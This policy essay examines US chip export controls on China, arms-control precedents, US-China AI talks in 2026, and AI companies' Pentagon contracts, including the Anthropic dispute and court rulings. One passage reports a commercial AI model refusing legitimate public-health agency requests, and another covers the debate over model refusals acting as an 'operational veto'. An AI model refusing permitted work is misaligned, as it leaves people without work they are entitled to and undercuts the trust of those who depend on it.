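Zilan Qian, a researcher who writes about Chinese AI, argues that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" because the label makes Chinese researchers suspicious of other safety work. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that the risk of catastrophe falls when fewer people have the means to build powerful AI. But it accepts that the controls create winners and losers, and that many supporters are hawks or protectionists with other motives. It advises American researchers not to expect help from Chinese colleagues.

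The motives are easier to tell apart when one asks what each would mean for selling H200s to a Chinese internet company.

Someone who wants to slow AI down would refuse to sell chips to China, but would also want limits on American companies, because export controls alone slow only one side. The controls may even leave more chips for American buyers, whose supply the January 2026 policy explicitly protects.

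Amodei would refuse the sale to preserve the United States' lead over China, while Kessler defended it as a way to strengthen American technology. They disagree about whether the benefit of China's dependence on American chips outweighs the computing power China gains.

Someone who wants to weaken China's armed forces might allow the sale if the chips stayed with the internet company. That is hard to ensure, because an army can rent computing power, buy chips from a reseller or use a civilian model that someone else trained.

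The case for calling the controls a safety measure is weaker than the reply's title suggests. The reply admits that the need to hold back Chinese models is "not immediately clear" on safety grounds, because today's models seem well below the level it considers dangerous. It suggests refusing to sell chips to China but letting Chinese companies rent them, so that Americans could watch for dangerous uses. The November 2026 rule moved in the opposite direction.

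### China's share of computing power

The clearest evidence that the controls work is China's small share of the world's AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected public information on 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China. But their data covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to publicise their supercomputers. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the United States would probably lead even without the controls.

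Smuggling reduces the controls' effect. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because most of the evidence comes from cases that journalists and investigators happen to uncover. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate the trade at $1 billion or more in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in 2025.

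Legal renting may have mattered more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. That is several times what Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China. Some of the loss would come from other customers in the newly restricted countries, and Kress expects no loss because other buyers are waiting. Still, the forecast suggests that Chinese companies had been getting a lot of computing power from abroad.

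### Chinese chips and Chinese models

China's own chip production is harder to judge. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, so 600,000 of them would have a total TPP of about 7.2 billion. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which Beijing was turning away, have more computing power, with a total TPP of about 9.5 billion.

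China therefore probably refused the H200s to guarantee customers for its own manufacturers, accepting a shortage in the meantime, rather than because it already had enough chips. Critics of the controls predicted this. When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and the restrictions on chipmaking machines have made it much harder for Huawei to catch up. The controls have probably made China more determined to produce its own chips but less able to do so.

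The strongest evidence against the controls is the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on a combined index of many tests. If the United States has five times the computing power but a lead of only seven months, either computing power matters less than supporters of the controls think, or Chinese companies have found ways to make up for having less. One way may be copying from American models, as Anthropic has alleged.

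Both supporters and critics of the controls cite DeepSeek. Its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, came close to the best American models in December 2024. Critics point out how few chips it needed. Supporters reply that Nvidia had designed the H800 to get around the first version of the rule, so V3 shows the harm done by a loophole. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, helped their case when he said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

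A chip shortage may also have effects that test scores don't measure. A company with few chips can train one excellent model but may struggle to run it for millions of customers or to try many research ideas at once. If AI begins to do much of the research on its successors, the limit on research could become very important. But Chinese companies have had years to adapt, and each improvement in efficiency lets them do more with the chips they have. The evidence so far fits a delay of some months better than a lead that keeps growing.

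### The effect on China's armed forces

The first reason BIS gave for the controls, limiting the Chinese military's access to advanced chips, has the least evidence behind it. In January 2024 Reuters examined tender documents and found that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips after the ban. An army can do a lot with a few hundred chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands an internet company needs to train a leading model.

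Autonomous weapons need even less computing power. A drone that recognises its target can run the necessary software on a small onboard computer such as Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin. The Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, which is below every threshold for processors on the list. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a module from the same family in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Russia is under much broader American export restrictions than China.

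## Denying technology compared with negotiating arms control

Export controls are a form of technology denial, in which a government unilaterally limits what a rival can build by withholding what the rival needs. In negotiated arms control, governments agree on limits that bind them all. Past cases suggest that denial alone mostly delays a rival, and that it works better when it supports a treaty that most of the affected countries have joined. In 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls while opening talks with China on AI. The controls didn't stop the talks, but neither government has yet accepted a limit that the other could check.

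### Who gives something up

| | Technology denial | Negotiated arms control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent it needs | The countries that make the technology | Every country it limits |
| Who has to obey | Sellers, and buyers who want a licence | Every member |
| How governments check | Licences, customs, spying, prosecutions | Declarations and inspections, though some treaties have neither |
| How it fails | Smuggling, homemade substitutes, suppliers that break ranks | Cheating, withdrawal, countries that never join |
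| How outsiders tend to see it | As a club protecting its advantage | As a common rule, unless some members keep special rights |

Denial differs from arms control mainly in that a country that denies technology to others keeps it for itself. This makes denial easy to start, since it doesn't require a rival's agreement or bring foreign inspectors into American data centres. But the target gets nothing in return, so it has a strong reason to evade the controls. A treaty member gives something up because the others do, and if it cheats, they may stop holding back too.

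A treaty can also preserve one side's advantage. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The researchers expect rivals to see an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way.

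### CoCom

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and several European allies set up in 1949. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. CoCom had no founding treaty. Each member enforced the lists under its own laws, and any member could block another's request for an exception.

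In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own designs. By the 1980s, Western estimates typically put Soviet computers and microelectronics between several years and a decade behind the West's. CoCom's export controls probably caused part of this gap, but central planning was also bad at producing electronics, and nobody can confidently separate the two effects.

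The supplier countries struggled to maintain common export controls. Britain wanted more trade with China, so in 1957 it stopped applying CoCom's stricter list for that country. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers to the Soviet navy's suppliers. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. CoCom closed in 1994, once its members no longer shared an enemy.

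Supporters of chip controls can point out that CoCom did not prevent arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, and a treaty eliminating a whole class of them in December 1987, a few months after the Toshiba scandal. However, CoCom mainly held back technology other than the missiles those treaties limited, and the Soviet Union had about as many missiles as the United States. With AI, the United States is withholding chips, which a treaty would probably also have to limit. If the United States and China froze their computing power at the shares that Pilz and colleagues found in 2025, China would have a fifth as much as the United States and might well see the agreement as another Baruch Plan.

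### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear policy combines denial with a treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

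India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions for nuclear exports and now has 48 members, including China. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell major nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the buyer accepts inspections of all its nuclear activities. A country can therefore escape most of the restrictions by accepting the treaty's terms. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to get off CoCom's list, and China has none under the chip controls.

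In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Today nine do. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan explain part of this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear suppliers' export rules also helped, by making a bomb programme slower, more expensive and harder to hide. They did not stop Pakistan, which never joined the treaty and used stolen centrifuge designs, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

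Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the nuclear powers enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions but neglect disarmament. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added to the resentment in 2008, when it exempted India from its export rules at Washington's request, although India hadn't joined the treaty. In 2017, after years of pressure from disarmament campaigners, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

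Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also reviews, would adapt the nuclear bargain to AI. Participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs, such as chips, from countries that stayed out. American chip policy towards China resembles only the withholding. Washington has not offered Beijing access to the best chips in exchange for regulating its own AI companies.

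### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids members to transfer them to anyone. The members reached this agreement in the same consensus-based forum that now discusses autonomous weapons.

Blinding lasers were new, but a Chinese state company was already offering one at arms fairs, and the US Army was preparing to buy a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the weapons, partly by describing what it would be like for thousands of young soldiers to come home blind. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser that autumn. China, Russia and the United States have all since joined the protocol, and armies have not adopted the weapons on a large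 scale.

All this happened without inspections, which the protocol does not provide for. Armies gave up very little. They kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the ban does not cover blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. Armies also had good reason to fear that cheap blinding weapons would spread to their enemies. The 2015 open letter made the same point about autonomous weapons. But armies today have already invested heavily in drones, and a ban on autonomous ones that target people would require them to give up much more than the laser protocol did.

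### How controls could help an agreement

Supporters of chip controls have three reasons to think the controls could lead to an agreement. The simplest is that holding China back gives governments more time to negotiate and engineers more time to work out how to check compliance. This is plausible, but only if they use the time for those purposes.

The controls might also give Washington something to trade, but only if Beijing wants the chips and Washington is willing to sell them in return for limits on AI. Neither condition clearly holds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and Beijing had withheld approval for most of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. More advanced chips would be a better bargaining tool. But HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi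 Show Warmth at APEC* reports that when Trump suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, the condition he mentioned was that they would no longer be the most advanced.

The best argument is that computing power can be counted. AI systems are hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues warn, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and use enough electricity to make a big data centre easy to notice. If governments know where those chips are, they can limit what people do with them.

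In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an unusually detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly three times the upper limit, though it needed far fewer chips than its American rivals. Members would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor its use.

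The 16-chip threshold makes sense given how long a hidden cluster would need to break the ban. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so 16 would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A thousand could do it in 12 days. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate was that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, so losing track of even 1% of a year's smuggled chips could be serious.

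Smuggling and competition from Huawei weaken the claim that export controls prepare the way for verification. Licences and customer checks create records of where Nvidia's chips go, but these records miss smuggled chips, and they will cover less and less of China's computing power if Chinese companies switch to Huawei. Inspectors could still count Huawei's chips, but only if Beijing let them into the factories.

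The fixed limit on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty would allow more dangerous systems as developers learn to do more with the same amount. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which is far harder to detect than a data centre. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement, much as nuclear suppliers restrict nuclear exports. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

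Counting chips would be almost no help in verifying a treaty on autonomous weapons. By the performance score used in US export controls, 16 H100 chips equal about 230 of the small Nvidia Orin computers that can run a drone's target recognition, and each drone needs only one. Such a treaty would have to rely on other evidence, such as the weapons' design, their software and how armies use them.

### How controls could get in the way

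Critics of chip controls think the controls make China less willing to negotiate. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, says he thinks Beijing can tell that Washington doesn't want to strangle it. His need to say this suggests that Beijing may doubt it.

The controls also reduce China's dependence on American chips. That dependence could help hold a deal together, because China would risk losing its supply if it broke the agreement. Trump acknowledges the problem in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), saying of the Chinese that if America won't sell them chips, "they'll make them themselves." Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was subsidising its chip industry anyway, and that an army would be foolish to rely on its enemy's chips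 for long.

Another worry is that the controls weaken Chinese officials and scientists who favour restraint, because colleagues can tell them that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as Qian's warning that calling export controls "AI safety" makes Chinese researchers suspicious. But a loss of trust could hinder cooperation on AI safety research. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. When the technology was complex, each side had to reveal sensitive information to give or get useful help, so cooperation depended heavily on trust.

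Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race shows how these effects could offset the benefit of a bigger lead. The leader in this model can maintain a level of safety s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the follower's enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) |
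|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Controls cause great resentment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Controls cause some resentment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| China catches up but the resentment stays | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| No controls, and an agreement eases relations | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Controls that raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 make the race safer as long as enmity stays below 0.75. If enmity rises to 0.8, the lead would have to exceed 0.32 to make up for it. In general, controls make the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does.

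The effect of controls also depends on how much enmity there is to begin with, because enmity can't exceed 1 in this model. If it is already 0.8, the controls can raise it only to 1, and a lead of 0.3 then gives a safety level of 0.3, compared with 0.25 before. A 50% larger lead always improves safety when enmity starts above two-thirds. The case for controls is therefore stronger if Beijing already regards an American victory as a disaster than if relations could still get much worse. Even then, the benefit lasts only as long as the lead. China could build enough of its own chips to catch up while still resenting the controls, which would leave the race more dangerous than if Washington had never imposed them.

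### The US–China talks of 2026

The Biden administration had already combined chip export controls with talks. It tightened the controls in October 2023, and a month later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The administration tightened the controls again two weeks later.

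*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical, though Washington calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

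The incident channel may be hard to set up. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would not require either country to build less AI or weaker weapons.

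In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, Washington announced its new restrictions on renting and shipping chips. China objected, but the restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

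They met anyway, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official account promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the article, thought Beijing needed to stop the spiral of controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. If she is right, the controls gave Washington some leverage, though it mostly gained a warm welcome. Military contacts also continued. The Korea Times reports that officers from both countries met in Shanghai on 18–20 November to discuss avoiding unsafe encounters between their forces. A separate memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

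The most important claim about the Shenzhen meeting came from Bessent, who said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day without giving details. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a more general version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

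Bessent's wording varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and then said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could satisfy the second version by having a general order an offensive and then letting drones choose whom to kill. The second version therefore requires much less than the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

These events are evidence against the claim that chip controls make talks impossible, though the two governments might have agreed on more without the controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, whereas critics blame the controls. If he is right, removing the controls would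 not help much, and might make Beijing more confident of winning.

### What disarmament organisations say about chips

Disarmament organisations seem to have said very little about chip controls. Stop Killer Robots' policy proposals address what a weapon does and how much control its user has, not limits on the sale of general-purpose chips. This is understandable, since the controls barely affect the small computers that drones use. But campaigners have therefore mostly stayed out of the policy on which the AI safety community has had the most influence.

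The movement does support some restrictions on exports. Humanitarian groups campaigned for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which forbids a member to supply conventional weapons that it knows would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Members must apply the same test to allies and rivals, whereas the chip controls depend mainly on the buyer's home country. A Brazilian or Malaysian company might reasonably see the November rule's exemption for its American competitors as protecting an American advantage.

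## How frontier AI companies became military suppliers

While Washington tightened export controls meant to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces, the leading American AI companies began to supply the US military. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had rules against military uses or against weapons. By July 2025, all but Meta had Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, as did Elon Musk's xAI. In 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on military use, and the Pentagon barred the company's models from military systems.

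### From bans to contracts

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the rules its customers agree to follow. It replaced an outright ban on military uses with a ban on harming people, which included developing or using weapons. OpenAI said that some national security work suited its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, secure open-source software, and that the old wording had left unclear whether such work was allowed.

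In October 2024 President Biden told national security agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster. On 4 November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, an exception to its licence, which forbids military use. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if the world built on American open models rather than Chinese ones.

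Three days later Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. Anthropic gave a more practical reason, saying that its model Claude would help officials get through large amounts of data quickly and leave the decisions to them. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on classified government networks.

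In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on systems that detect and respond to attacking drones. Altman said this would protect American soldiers and support US-led efforts to make AI uphold democratic values. OpenAI still banned the use of its technology for weapons, but it regarded an anti-drone system as a way to protect people rather than harm them.

In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had signed the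 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. Google's new principles commit it to human oversight and respect for international law, but don't list any uses it will refuse.

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025 and announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, for building prototypes for both office work and combat. OpenAI emphasised health care for soldiers and defence against hackers, Google its cloud computing, Anthropic the responsible use of AI in defence, and xAI faster government services.

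Meta, OpenAI and Google had all used a version of the argument that democracies are safer when they have the best AI. That argument does not establish which military uses are acceptable, so each company had to decide for itself.

### What a usage policy can stop

A usage policy restrains an army mainly because the army or its contractor has promised to follow it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers, on the platforms of partners that had accepted the company's policy. If officials used it for mass surveillance of Americans, they would break the contract, and Anthropic could complain, sue or withhold its next model.

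But Anthropic would first have to find out, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one. The scoring system couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it.

Contracts also don't stop people who are willing to ignore them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. Meta's licence forbade this, but the company could do little except object.

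Developers also train models to refuse some requests, which works even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used. But this fails when the model can't recognise such a request. For example, an analyst could ask it to sort the vehicles in aerial photographs by type without mentioning that a drone will attack some of them. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

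A usage policy therefore works best when the customer intends to follow it. It can still affect a less willing customer, because military lawyers have to take a signed contract seriously.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development.

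On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. Around the same time, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but officials began to doubt that they could rely on Claude during operations.

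Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The second threat contradicted the first by implying that a supposedly dangerous product was indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes his statement that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, writing that they might one day be essential to national defence but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve them. Stop Killer Robots would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, however reliable it became.

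About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

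### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, as the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic. It also bars the Pentagon from letting the AI independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

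The last condition removes much of the limit. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on them requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and, for most such weapons, a review by senior officials. A weapon that chose its own human targets could pass that review and satisfy OpenAI's contract, but Anthropic's exception would have prohibited it.

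The surveillance clause changed within days. At first it barred only unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information and otherwise deferred to existing law, which lets agencies buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The ban seems to go further than the law, which makes it harder to explain the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as simply the Pentagon's refusal to accept any limit beyond the law.

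OpenAI puts more weight on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones, it keeps its own safety filters, and employees with security clearances oversee the work. That would give it a better view of classified use than Anthropic had. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for drones with a radio link. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't gain broader permissions by loosening its own rules. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safety layer was "safety theater".

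### Who should decide

The government's most persuasive argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public doesn't choose an AI company's directors. The America First Policy Institute's *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That’s a problem* argues that only people accountable to Americans should decide how the military uses technology. A company that makes missiles doesn't pick their targets. If the few companies with the best models all adopted the same two exceptions, they would have set military policy for the whole country without a vote in Congress.

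The government also argues that commanders need to know in advance that a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Such a call would be useless during a missile attack that lasts a few minutes. At the appeal hearing in May, a government lawyer called this "an operational veto" and said the software could contain restrictions the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

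Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It says it was describing what its product can safely do, as any manufacturer should. It also argues that Congress wrote the existing surveillance laws before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Requiring that uses be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually interpret the law for secret operations and judges rarely see their interpretations. Congress could settle the matter by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would answer the government's complaint about unelected company executives.

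The democratic argument gives the government a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't show that a company that declines a contract is a security risk. The reliability argument comes closer, but it applies to every model that refuses some requests, including OpenAI's.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws Hegseth had used go to different judges.

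| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the product | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
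| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and its "rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" in his post. The government's only written case against the company was a four-page memo warning of back doors. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also noted that Michael had continued negotiating with a company he called hostile.

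The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interfering in how the military obtains vital technology during the war with Iran. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law applied because training a model to refuse tasks is a way of manipulating it. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes his view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks.

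The two courts differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its usage policy through Claude itself. Lin called the policy purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, so a defence system might fail to act when needed. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon already has but could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch obvious refusals but might miss one that appears only in an unusual situation.

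They also disagreed about the motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority blamed the contract dispute, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety for years. The contract dispute explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Lin's finding of retaliation better explains that.

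Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that contractors would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The majority's reading seems to cover OpenAI's safety filters too, though Hegseth would still have to find that they endangered national security.

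### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Seventeen former officials, including the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. They objected, Vincent reports, that the Pentagon never explained how it could lawfully carry out mass domestic surveillance.

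On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with its argument that the case is about who controls the armed forces. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

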